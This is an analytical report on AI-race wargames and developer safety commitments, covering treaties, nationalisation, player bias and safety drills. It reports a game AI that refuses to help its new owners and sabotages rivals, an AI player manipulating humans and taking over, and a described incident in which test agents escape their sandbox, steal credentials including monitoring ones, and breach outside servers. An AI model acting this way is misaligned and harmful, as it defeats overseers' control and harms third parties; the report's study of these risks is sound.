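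Players may defect in the closing minutes because they know no turn follows, but there are other explanations. Late agreements are made in haste, so they probably have the weakest verification, and players are also closest to the prize at the end. Facilitators could separate these explanations by hiding when the session will finish. They might roll a die after each turn and stop on a 1 or 2, so that another turn always follows with probability 2/3. In the example, that is just enough to sustain cooperation if inspectors catch half the cheats and players value a future point as much as a present one. If defections still clustered around the moment when RTAI came within reach, knowing when the game ends would not be the main cause.

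That result would matter outside the game because real companies have no facilitator to announce the final round. A developer might still act as if it were in a final round if it believed the first superintelligence would settle the race for good.

### A pause that held and a deal that failed

Attempts at an agreement also differed between the two versions of the AI Futures exercise that one player compared. In the first, which resembled Plan A, a worried and competent American government proposed an international agreement to pause for as long as possible.

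China had little choice but to agree. If the talks failed, the United States could still win the race at some risk of an AI takeover, whereas China would probably lose. China was therefore willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. The pause held and the humans won easily.

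In the second session, "Optimal China", the worried player was the Chinese government, which considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance of AI unacceptable. Play began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to build a coalition or close the gap in computing power. Even if it was ahead on safety and put all its resources into catching up, it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that weren't concerned about an AI takeover. There was no pause, and the AIs won easily.

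The leader's fears matter more than its rival's, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the United States would win a race 80 per cent of the time and China 20 per cent. Each side gets the whole future, worth 1, if it wins with a safe AI, and nothing if its rival wins or the AI takes over. A deal makes the AI safe and gives each side half. If *p* is the chance that a rushed AI is safe, racing is worth 0.8*p* to the United States, so it should sign only when *p* is below 0.625. Racing is worth at most 0.2 to China, so it should always sign. Making the American government more worried can therefore change the outcome, while making the Chinese government more worried can't, because it already wants the deal.

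China could try to win American agreement by offering a larger share. If it offered the United States 80 per cent, even an American government that was only slightly worried should accept. But a Chinese government that regards American dominance as unacceptable can hardly make that offer. One of the organisers thought China could have pressed harder for a deal early on, and wanted to replay the scenario to see whether that would work.

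The AI player also exploited the lack of an agreement. It could influence people through the AI advisers that everyone important came to need, and it used conflicts between humans to advance its goals. When a power struggle broke out inside an American developer, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions an AI receives before it starts work. At one point, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan's chip factories then became even more important, because each month's output made up a larger share of what was left.

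Two sessions aren't enough to show that a pause works if Washington leads it and fails if Beijing does. The AI player draws the AI's goals again each session, and the account describes them only for the second, in which the AI wanted power. The first group may have faced a friendlier AI, and the players may also have differed. The account comes from one participant, who followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The participant therefore did not reveal their own role, so it is hard to judge which parts of the negotiations they saw at first hand. They also doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the one in the game, whose persuasiveness probably contributed to the humans' defeat.

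A better comparison would keep the AI's goals and the starting position the same and change only which government was worried. Several groups would have to play each version, because one skilled negotiator could reverse the result.

### When agreements lasted

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw the best chances of a good outcome when players recognised the size of the problem early, built trust over years of game time, and then signed treaties with rigorous verification of both states and companies. Players who start early have more to lose by cheating because they have many turns ahead of them. They also have more time to arrange inspections, which compete with recruitment and research for their attention.

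Inspections may still miss the important things, since inspectors can count chips without finding out what a model is doing. In a comment on an AI Futures Project post, one reader argued that an audit leaves room for cheating if it can read only part of what happens inside a model and the developer can steer the audit. An agreement that limits computing power is less exposed to this problem than one that allows development to continue as long as the models are safe.

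Governments can impose the immediate penalty that agreements between companies lack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that companies usually cooperate only when states intervene, either by taking them over or by forming partnerships with them. This solves the problem between companies but moves it to governments. In some games, governments controlled development and had signed an international agreement, but deception undid the agreement and global stability collapsed.

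The facilitators also came to see guarantees of autonomy as often necessary. These are promises that whoever builds RTAI first will let other states keep their own governments and values, which gives a state that is losing the race less reason to attack. But the winner has to keep the promise after it has won, when nobody may be strong enough to enforce it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues imagine that China has promised to let Western states build their own RTAI and ask what would stop it from reneging. They propose building technical safeguards into the AI systems and letting other parties check that they are there. This would require rivals to cooperate on their most sensitive security technology to an unprecedented degree.

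The characters' interests don't fully explain the goodwill behind the successful agreements. According to the facilitators, games tended to go better when players overcame the competitive instincts of the actors they represented. A player who does that may have found a better strategy for the actor, or may have stopped portraying it. Either way, the agreement is evidence that a cooperative solution exists, but much weaker evidence that real leaders would choose it. In the Plan A session, the organisers wrote the goodwill into the American government's role.

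Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, raises the same objection to the written version of Plan A, arguing that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change on which the policy depends. The organisers also favour Plan A. Kokotajlo argues for it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), saying that none of the default paths through superintelligence is safe. Friedman acknowledges, though, that the writers present Plan A as a recommendation. Individually, they give it only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening.

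They don't expect the agreement to last indefinitely, either. Friedman reports that they estimate a roughly 48 per cent chance that it will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, and a participant in the forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A* also says that they expect the agreement to fall apart eventually.

The AI Futures Project is more confident that secret cheating would fail. It estimates a less than 10 per cent chance that a covert Chinese project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win, and concludes that China would not find the attempt worthwhile. A reader objected that China would gain even if the covert project failed, because the treaty would slow the United States down. But the treaty would slow the United States down even if China complied, so this is a better reason for China to sign than to cheat. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on what China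 would lose if inspectors found the project, and if the treaty sets no immediate penalty, that loss depends on what happens in the next turn.

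## What happens when governments put pressure on developer players?

A government can punish a company for breaking a safety agreement, which rival companies can hardly do. But governments in these games also want things from companies, such as weapons or a lead over the other side. A developer player's own government, as well as its competitors, may therefore push it to break its safety promises.

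### National blocs

In Intelligence Rising, the Chinese government and company teams cooperate so closely that their players spend most turns around the same table, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Together they have four policy actions a turn and can plan their research jointly. The company typically helps when the state asks.

American companies usually side with Washington too, but they often want something in return, such as lighter regulation. They can bargain because their AI talent and spare cash grow to match or exceed what the government could put into AI. This may also explain why they act without their government's knowledge more often than Chinese companies do, since a company that needs little from the government has less to lose if it is caught.

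Some of these bargains are over autonomous weapons. Companies often object to developing them, but in many cases the work goes ahead in secret as part of a deal. The other teams may then think the company refused on principle.

A weapons deal can lead a developer to break a safety promise even if the deal's terms don't cover safety. In the earlier example, Alphabet had six units of talent and had promised the American team to put as many into safety as into more advanced AI. Suppose the American team now asks for two units for weapons. If Alphabet takes both from the breakthrough project, its chance of success there drops from 70 to 33 per cent. If it takes both from safety, the chance stays at 70 per cent, but safety research gets one unit instead of three. Taking one from each would keep the promised balance and leave a 56 per cent chance. But Alphabet made the promise to the American team,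 which can waive it to get its weapons sooner.

In most games, states race each other through companies by funding them, buying their services or partnering with them. The American government team tends to care most about competing with China, and the companies care most about developing AI quickly, so neither has much reason to slow the other down.

When the US and Chinese governments stay largely out of AI development, Western companies are more likely to reach RTAI first, but they often neglect safety. China sometimes responds with force, especially when two American companies are racing each other and cutting safety work. The facilitators found that military conflict never improved the final stage of a game. It destroys data centres and safety research and gives the surviving teams a reason to rush.

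### Partnerships and takeovers

Late in a game, governments often try to nationalise companies or form public-private partnerships, in which the state and a company run a project together. China might nationalise Tencent or Baidu. The United States might take a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division, but complete takeovers are less common there.

The rules partly produce this difference. An American team that tries to nationalise a company has to pass extra checks. One tests internal stability, which represents opposition in Congress. Another sets the government's soft power against the company's, which represents the company fighting back in court. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every takeover attempt needs a roll with a 70 per cent chance of success, and that an American attempt must also pass a check with a 50 per cent chance. The American team then succeeds 35 per cent of the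 time. If each team tries twice, China takes over its company in 91 per cent of games and the United States in 58 per cent.

A takeover becomes harder the longer the American team waits, because companies gather soft power and money as the game goes on. The facilitators think this is also why American teams very rarely use the Defense Production Act, which they say effectively allows federal agencies to take control of firms critical to national security. Players who expect a takeover to fail may choose a partnership instead, since the facilitators describe the extra checks only for full takeovers.

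The designers' assumption may well be realistic. *Soft Nationalization*, a forum essay on how Washington might control AI developers, argues that full government consolidation is legally, politically and practically unlikely, and that control will instead grow step by step as security concerns grow. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces wider public interest in nationalisation to the US Department of War's confrontation with Anthropic in early 2026. But if a rule makes American takeovers difficult, their rarity in the games adds no evidence that they would be rare in reality. The three facilitators also acknowledge that they ruled differently on nationalisation.

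In American partnerships, the company often keeps the final decision about deployment, so the government may end up giving military protection to a system whose deployment it cannot block. When the Chinese government takes over a developer, it gains much firmer control, and the facilitators found that this arrangement held up better when something unexpected happened near the end of the game.

They also observed that China was generally more successful at developing safe RTAI, in large part because its companies were the easiest to nationalise. Players on the Chinese government team put talent into safety research or had Tencent do so. The usual dispute between a government and its companies over who should commit resources to safety hardly arises when the same players control both.

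However, a Chinese team that cared only about speed could use the same state control to cancel Tencent's safety projects. The good results depended on players who portrayed Beijing as careful about AI, and many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. The finding is therefore better evidence that a cautious owner can enforce safety work than that the real Chinese government would be cautious.

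### A takeover that the AI resisted

In the AI Futures Project session mentioned earlier, an AI stopped work after the Trump administration and its allies took over the company, which was racing China.

According to one participant, the AI's goals were mostly good. It wanted what its developers had set out for it in a document, including a flourishing future for humanity, but it also tended to chase short-term rewards in ways they hadn't intended. It refused to help build more capable AI because it doubted that the new leaders shared the document's goals.

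The participant did not describe what happened to the company's safety promises. The new leaders had not made those promises and were in a race, so they would have had reason to drop them. Any promise to stop work if the AI began refusing instructions would have been especially awkward to keep, because the company would have had to pause whenever the AI disapproved of its owners. Retraining the AI to obey would have removed the only known check on the new leadership.

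A reader in the same online discussion pointed out that an AI which refuses to build its successor has the same problem as a company that pauses, because another company's AI may carry on. The AI was still willing to sabotage China's projects, which was one answer to that problem. The session showed one way a takeover could slow a company down, but the restraint came from the AI, and neither the government nor the company had chosen it.

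### Officials without a company to answer them

RAND's Day After AGI exercises approach the same relationship from the government's side. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in the first year or so. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

Each exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation. In most of the published runs they play the Principals Committee, the senior officials on the US National Security Council, with the facilitator as National Security Advisor. They represent the interests of their office but don't have to imitate whoever holds it. A briefing describes a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they debate what to recommend to the president. A second briefing then describes what happens next, and the situation has usually worsened. Notetakers record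 which judgements the group struggled with and which capabilities and plans it wished it had.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario that comes closest to a government dealing with a developer. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have already crossed a performance threshold for AGI and asks for direct government support.

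The participants could not simply accept the company's claim and wanted a way to judge it. They also wanted a framework for dealing with companies as the technology grows more powerful. Much of the debate was about how to help the companies. Participants often favoured investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified sensitive or even classified data that the government could share. The report's key takeaways include these offers but no safety conditions. Real support on those terms would speed up a company's work without giving it any reason to keep its promises.

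Participants disagreed about the risks. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The same company could face pressure to hurry or hold back, depending on which officials won the argument. Predd and colleagues don't report how many participants took each side.

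Smith and colleagues describe four runs of the rogue-agent scenario, in which an initial cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and officials learn a week later that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. Companies appear mainly as sources of help. Participants noted that the government might need to partner with developers just to analyse the attacking agents, because AI talent is concentrated in the private sector. At least some participants in every run also wanted plans for continuing AI research during a cyberattack, because they thought that only AI-enabled defences could cope with such attacks in future. This suggests that officials might press developers to build faster after an AI disaster.

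These are partly the views of analysts rather than officials. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In the third run, nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts, whereas all 11 in the fourth had government experience.

Experienced officials are probably better evidence of how a government would think than students playing a president. But nobody plays the developer in the Two Moonshots scenario, so the company can't exaggerate its test results, reject the government's terms, accept money while hiding a second project, or cite its safety framework when officials ask it to hurry. In Intelligence Rising, American companies treat their government in many of these ways, so RAND's participants may have found the company easier to deal with than a real one would be.

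RAND has also run exercises with players in other roles. Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026) summarises one in which players acted as business and civil society leaders. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND exercises to examine how such actors could reduce the risks of AI where governments are too slow. But business leaders can play a large part in a crisis without running a frontier developer. A direct test would need two people to play the company in Two Moonshots, with private test results and a published promise to pause that those results might trigger.

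### Effects on safety promises

No published account follows one company's safety promise through a government's demand to break or keep it. The best available comparison is how often each kind of pressure appeared, and the impressions of Intelligence Rising's facilitators suggest that pressure that weakens promises was more common. States raced each other through companies in most games, and weapons deals featured in quite a few. Both reward a company for speed or take talent that could have gone into safety.

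Enforcement needs a government that controls the company and also wants restraint. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that nationalisation backed by an international agreement offers the best chance of a good ending, but they saw that combination in only a small number of games, and it didn't always last. The American-led pause in the Plan A session is another example, though the organisers had made that government unusually worried. The Chinese teams that assigned Tencent's talent to safety are a weaker example, since the facilitators don't mention any promise by Tencent that the state was enforcing.

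The facilitators report that direct competition between states, which often leads to attempts at nationalisation, occurred in a large minority of games. They count partnerships as nationalisation here, so the number of full takeovers is unknown. No team delayed RTAI over imminent safety concerns, including any team under state control. If state ownership made those games safer, it probably did so earlier, by getting safety research done and stopping a government and its companies from working against each other.

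Government attention can also fade before a company reaches that point. In some games, governments took strong action on AI safety early and then turned to other goals. American teams sometimes used all their actions in a turn to try to win the next election. A company that made a safety promise in the second turn, when the government was attentive, could reach RTAI in the sixth without the US government checking whether it had kept that promise.

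## Does it matter who plays the lab leaders?

Most people who play AI company leaders in these games have probably never led a real AI company. Students, think-tank staff, AI safety researchers and some AI company employees have taken the role. If these players are more careful than real executives, or portray executives as more reckless than they really are, the games will give a misleading picture of how well developers keep their safety promises.

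### Who has played

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found groups for the 43 Intelligence Rising games by word of mouth, so players tended to come from circles already interested in AI strategy and risk. Most were young, well educated and fairly affluent. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and existing groups arranged the rest. Twenty-one games were held in the UK, seven in the United States, seven in other countries and eight online.

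At least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge of AI, but the facilitators set a low bar for counting a game. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training to join those fields. In the remaining 14, at least a couple of players were working in those fields or training to join them.

Having a couple of experts in a game may not affect how a company behaves. If two of ten players are experts and the facilitator assigns seats at random, a company team of three has a 47 per cent chance of including neither expert, and a team of two has a 62 per cent chance. An expert in AI governance may also know little about how a company's leaders make decisions.

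The four games for AI companies are the most likely to have put insiders in the developer role. The preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues dates them to May 2021, September 2021, April 2022 and May 2023, but its list of games omits the companies' names and the players' seniority. Two of the four teams in each game represent governments, so some company employees presumably played presidents and ministers.

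All four company games and 33 of the other 39 games also took place before Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Players in those games could invent a promise to pause, but they had no real developer's published framework to follow or break.

Less is known about the players in the AI Futures Project's exercise. They have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But at least some sessions follow the Chatham House Rule, and the public descriptions don't reveal who played the company's leaders. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, played the AI rather than a chief executive in the session he describes.

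Community sessions draw different players. Ω Labs recommends that players read *AI 2027* beforehand, so whoever plays the leading company may have just read about OpenBrain's chief executive proposing a compromise that hardly slows the company down. In its notice, Ω Labs also asks players to do what the real actor would do, and for many of them the scenario may be the most detailed description they have read of how such an actor thinks.

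The published descriptions of both games don't mention any current chief executive of a frontier developer among the players. A chief executive may have played in private, and D. Scott Phoenix planned to present The Endgame to AI executives.

Developers send staff to government drills. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes an exercise that the US cybersecurity agency CISA held at Microsoft's offices in Virginia in June 2024. Firstpost's *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia working with US federal agencies* reports that more than 50 AI experts took part for four hours, including representatives of Amazon Web Services and Palantir. CISA did not disclose the simulated incident, but the exercise covered current threats and how companies and government could share information on them.

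A company risks little by joining a drill against hackers. In a game about an AI race, its executives would have to show competitors, and perhaps officials, whether they would keep a safety promise when doing so hurt the company. Their lawyers might well advise them not to take part.

### What a player's background changes

Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players from technical AI backgrounds often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business tended to emphasise governance or markets. On a company team of two or three, one person's habits can easily determine what the team talks about.

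The facilitators don't say whether either group did more safety research or kept more promises. An engineer who is absorbed in the next breakthrough may also better understand what could go wrong with it. Backgrounds varied mostly between games, so a session full of engineers might also have had a different date, facilitator or client, any of which could explain a difference in how the company teams played.

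The players came mostly from the United States and Europe, and many were much more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones. But the facilitators doubt that confident players were necessarily more accurate. A player who has watched many interviews with Sam Altman may find him easy to imitate, but interviews are little evidence of how he would respond in private to a bad test result.

Within each game, the people playing companies and governments usually came from the same group, yet players generally portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government. Players' backgrounds can't explain that gap unless the more reckless players tended to choose company roles. If they didn't, the gap must come from the companies' position in the game or from what players believe AI companies are like.

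The four games for AI companies are too few to establish much about whether insiders behave differently. No team in any of the 43 games, including these four, delayed RTAI over imminent safety concerns. But if teams of insiders would really delay half the time, and each of the four games reached one deployment decision, all four teams would still deploy about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). If only two games reached a decision, the figure would be 25 per cent.

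### Experts in security wargames

AI Futures Project compares the value of its scenario to that of the US military gaming out a conflict over Taiwan. Security wargames have a longer history, and their players have often included officials who might face similar decisions in their jobs.

Reid Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied declassified records of 26 political-military wargames played by American elites with experience of diplomatic and military strategy. These players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. An outsider who had learned about Cold War generals from films might have been much quicker to launch when playing one. Insiders can therefore be more restrained than their popular image, and the same could be true of AI executives.

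Pauly studied games with elite players and had no matching set in which ordinary people faced the same crises, so the records can't show how much experience contributed to the elites' behavior. There is also a long-standing taboo against using nuclear weapons, whereas AI companies normally release powerful new models, and an executive's experience may make a release feel more routine.

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players. They varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear forces, and whether its own nuclear forces were vulnerable to such a weapon. Teams that feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from teams whose overconfidence in their cyber weapon encouraged more aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces.

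The experiment tested the effect of information, not the difference between elites and novices. But the same design could be used to answer the question about AI companies if the organisers kept the crisis the same and varied who plays. RAND's exercises have come close to this by accident. In the rogue-agent scenario that Smith and colleagues describe, one run consisted mostly of junior analysts and another entirely of people with government experience. With only four runs, though, any difference between the groups could be due to one persuasive participant.

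### Language models as players

Replacing people with language models would make it easy to play a game hundreds of times. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The humans and the models broadly agreed, but the models differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. The discussions that the models simulated among team members were unrealistically harmonious. Telling a model that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices.

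Hogan and Brennen (2024) got a different result in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, so language models may still be useful for finding out whether the player matters. In their system, Snow Globe, simulated players write whatever action they like, whereas Lamparth's models chose from prewritten options. Another model, acting as moderator, turns the actions into a story about what happens next and is instructed to include unexpected consequences.

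Hogan and Brennen had two models play the leaders of fictional countries that claimed the same province. Each leader was either a "dove", told to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk". The researchers ran each combination 20 times, with each move covering a year.

| Leader of the country defending its sovereignty | Leader of the country seeking to unify its people | Runs with armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
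| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 |

The increase from 4 to 14 is too large to put down to luck, but the increase from 1 to 4 could be luck. If the two combinations were equally dangerous, a gap at least that wide would appear about a third of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.34). Hogan and Brennen advise against putting much trust in the raw probabilities.

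The hawks' instructions also told them to pursue their goals even if it meant starting a war. When a model told it may start a war does so more often, this shows that it can follow an instruction, not how a hawkish politician would behave. Likewise, a model told to play a chief executive who will "win at any cost" would presumably break its safety promise, which would teach the researcher very little about chief executives.

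Snow Globe can also simulate an organisation dealing with problems caused by its own AI. In HAIWIRE, an existing tabletop exercise, participants draw a random AI incident and then a series of complications, and explain how they would respond. Hogan and Brennen replaced the whole group with a single model, which finished in under a minute, while people may need 20 minutes or more. In a similar exercise, a simulated data scientist was more likely than a simulated lawyer to raise concerns about training data, and the lawyer was more likely to mention legal compliance.

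This resembles the difference that Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw between technical and policy players, but it may only reflect the usual associations of the words "data scientist" and "lawyer" in text. Teams in Snow Globe don't really argue, either. Each simulated member proposes an action, and the member acting as leader combines the proposals into one response. In a real developer, a safety team might leak a memo or refuse to sign off on a release. Merging everyone's suggestions tends to remove this kind of conflict, in which a safety promise often matters most.

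A model playing an AI executive could be more cautious than a person, because its developer has probably trained it to avoid causing harm. Its training data may also include *AI 2027* and papers about these games, which could push it towards acting like the reckless companies in those stories. Twenty runs of one model are closer to asking one person the same question 20 times than to asking 20 people. Running several models from different developers would help, though they may have learned from much of the same text.

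Language models could still be good substitutes for players when the aim is to test a game. Trial runs with models could show that one side nearly always wins, or that rewording a safety promise changes how often players keep it. Models can also fill minor roles, as the AI Futures Project wants in its online version. Snow Globe allows any mixture of people and models, so one person could play a chief executive while models play the staff. A person would then still make the developer's decision, the one researchers most need to observe.

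### Which way the bias could run

Players who worry about AI risk may bring that worry to the role, which should make their companies more willing to hold back than real ones. If so, real executives would be even less likely to wait than the players in Intelligence Rising, none of whom delayed RTAI for safety.

The opposite bias is also plausible. Players may set aside their own views and act as they expect an executive would. A professional critic of AI companies might deploy a system they would personally have shelved, because they think a real chief executive would be unlikely to delay. The finding would then mostly reflect what people in the AI safety community believe about executives.

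Both could happen in one session. A player might urge governments to fund safety research early in the game because they believe in it, then deploy at the end because "that's what the company would do". To the facilitators, this would look like the hypocrisy they attribute to company players.

Real leaders also differ from players in ways unrelated to their opinions of AI. They may own shares worth a fortune and have spent years hearing warnings that came to nothing, which would make them more willing to take risks. But they could also lose their jobs, face lawsuits or be blamed for deaths, while players face no such consequences for what they do in the game. It isn't obvious which pressures are stronger.

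Replacing the players with real executives would introduce another bias, because executives have reputations to protect. Even under the Chatham House Rule, an executive playing in front of a dozen influential people might keep a promise that they would break in their own boardroom. Responsible behavior by a chief executive in a game is therefore weaker evidence of how they would act in reality than irresponsible behavior would be.

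### A test that would separate the two

The test could use a single decision. Each team of two would lead a company that has publicly promised to pause if its newest model deceives its testers. The team would learn that this has just happened, that fixing the problem will take four months and that a rival is three months behind. It would then choose privately whether to pause. Teams would earn no points for winning the race.

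Organisers would run three versions of the test. In the first, AI safety researchers would decide as they would if they ran the company. In the second, other safety researchers would decide as they think the company's current leaders would. In the third, people who hold or have recently held senior jobs at AI developers would decide as themselves. All three versions would use the same scenario and the same wording of the promise, and nobody would rule on the consequences of players' decisions, so the facilitator would have little room to influence the result.

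The table shows what the results might look like, with invented percentages of teams that pause.

| Explanation | Researchers as themselves | Researchers as executives | Company managers as themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players' own caution carries over into the role | 60% | 55% | 20% |
| Players act out a reckless executive | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| The situation matters more than the player | 15% | 15% | 15% |

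Comparing the last two columns shows the direction of the bias. If researchers playing executives pause more often than the managers do, games with such players make companies look too careful, and if they pause less often, too reckless. The first column helps to explain the difference. In the second row, the researchers would themselves pause but don't expect an executive to.

With about 32 teams playing each version, the test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 10 and 40 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The three versions would need 96 teams of two, or 192 people, about a third as many as Schneider and colleagues had. The test would be a decision game, a format that Gruetzemacher and colleagues say loses little when played online. Researchers could test the wording on language models first, so that confusing sentences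 don't waste the time of people who are hard to recruit.

Finding 64 senior people from AI developers would be the difficult part. Some would refuse, and those who agreed might be the most confident of their own good behaviour. Their answers would also have no consequences for them, whereas a real four-month pause could lose their company its lead. The organisers could partly correct for this by asking each manager, anonymously, what their former or current colleagues would do in the same position. If managers said they would pause but expected most of their colleagues not to, their answers about themselves would probably be too flattering.

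## How do developers rehearse their own safety commitments?

AI developers can run safety drills with their own staff and systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised in writing to hold such drills, but neither appears to have published the results of one in which its leaders had to decide whether to stop work on a model.

### Promises to practise

OpenAI (2023) committed to safety drills in the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies by having the organisation work out its default responses in advance. The Safety Advisory Group would call for them, with a recommended minimum of one a year. The company's announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was firmer, promising that a dedicated team "will conduct regular safety drills".

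OpenAI also wanted to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". Unlike a fire drill, which assumes that everyone wants to leave the building, this clause allowed for the possibility that people in the company would have reasons not to follow safety procedures. That makes it the closest of these promises to what the games try to explore.

A drill under OpenAI's 2023 framework would have shown how long a decision takes. In an emergency, the Preparedness team could ask the advisory group to treat a report as urgent. The group's chair would send a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. The leadership could also act without the group. thezvi wanted every group with a say to have a "big red button" that would halt work at once, and argued that a veto for engineers would have prevented the launch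 of the space shuttle Challenger. The framework had no such button, so a drill would have needed the chief executive or a delegate to rehearse the decision.

No date, scenario or result of a drill under this clause appears to be public. The clause dates from 2023, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. The clause is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI requires of itself now.

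In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised procedures for three kinds of incident and exercises to practise them: a pause in training after a model reached a danger threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe flaw in a model already in use. If a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was ready. The company said it would prepare internal stakeholders for this possibility.

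Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and, among other things, changed its promises about pausing. The governance section of version 3.0 contains seven commitments, and that of version 3.4, from July 2026, contains eight. None of them concerns exercises. Both versions require regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must describe its threat models, test results and safeguards, and admit when it has missed its own goals, but the required contents don't include exercise results. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but can hardly fault the company for skipping exercises that the policy no longer requires.

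Anthropic may still run readiness exercises. It documents its compliance with laws such as California's SB 53 separately, and security teams often practise without telling the public. But Anthropic (2026) has used its policy page to disclose small lapses, such as a round of evaluations that finished three days late, and the May 2026 version of that page lists no readiness exercise from the years in which the policy promised them. Since the company disclosed a three-day delay, it might be expected to mention a rehearsed pause, unless it thought the details too sensitive.

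Anthropic has published the output of a different kind of rehearsal. Its earlier policy required a written argument, called an affirmative case, once a model could automate enough AI research. The argument had to identify the risks from misaligned models and explain how the company had reduced them. Anthropic wrote a trial version about its existing systems to find out early what would be difficult. This tested whether the company could produce the document, but not whether anyone would hold back a model if the argument turned out to be weak.

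No drill results from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI appear to be public either. Some of these companies joined the CISA and Army exercises, but the public accounts of those exercises don't mention any company's promise to hold back a model.

### An unplanned drill

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 tested OpenAI's readiness more thoroughly than any rehearsal on public record. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, AI agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test when they used a previously unknown flaw in a package server to reach the internet. They then moved through OpenAI's research network and found a way into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Inside OpenAI, they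 could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring sensors.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by autonomous agents, and OpenAI contacted the company without knowing of its own involvement. On 19 July, OpenAI traced suspicious activity in its network to its cybersecurity tests and began revoking stolen credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help revoke the stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that the activity it had traced was part of the attack Hugging Face had disclosed.

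Axios also reports that on 19 July the agents identified a vulnerability in a machine underlying their test environment. If so, at least some of them were apparently still working three days after Hugging Face went public.

OpenAI (2026) responded with a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee and brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. It also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out most of the weeks when warning signs had appeared and all of the days when staff worked out what had happened. The main evidence about the company's response is therefore its own account.

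OpenAI concludes in its technical report that guardrails it already used in its commercial products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. Those guardrails were apparently not running where the agents were. A tabletop exercise for executives would probably have missed this gap, because the discussion would have started with someone announcing that the guardrails had detected the behaviour. A live test that harmlessly imitated an escape in the research network could have found it.

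Anthropic had a similar gap. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation that led Anthropic to report three incidents in July. Its models had reached real computer systems from an outside evaluator's test environment, which someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The environment's configuration was largely Anthropic's only defence. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

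This happened after a large effort to improve security, in which Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from April 2026. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. But the effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. If the same staff had designed a drill, they would probably have left evaluations out too, which is a good reason to let outsiders choose the scenario.

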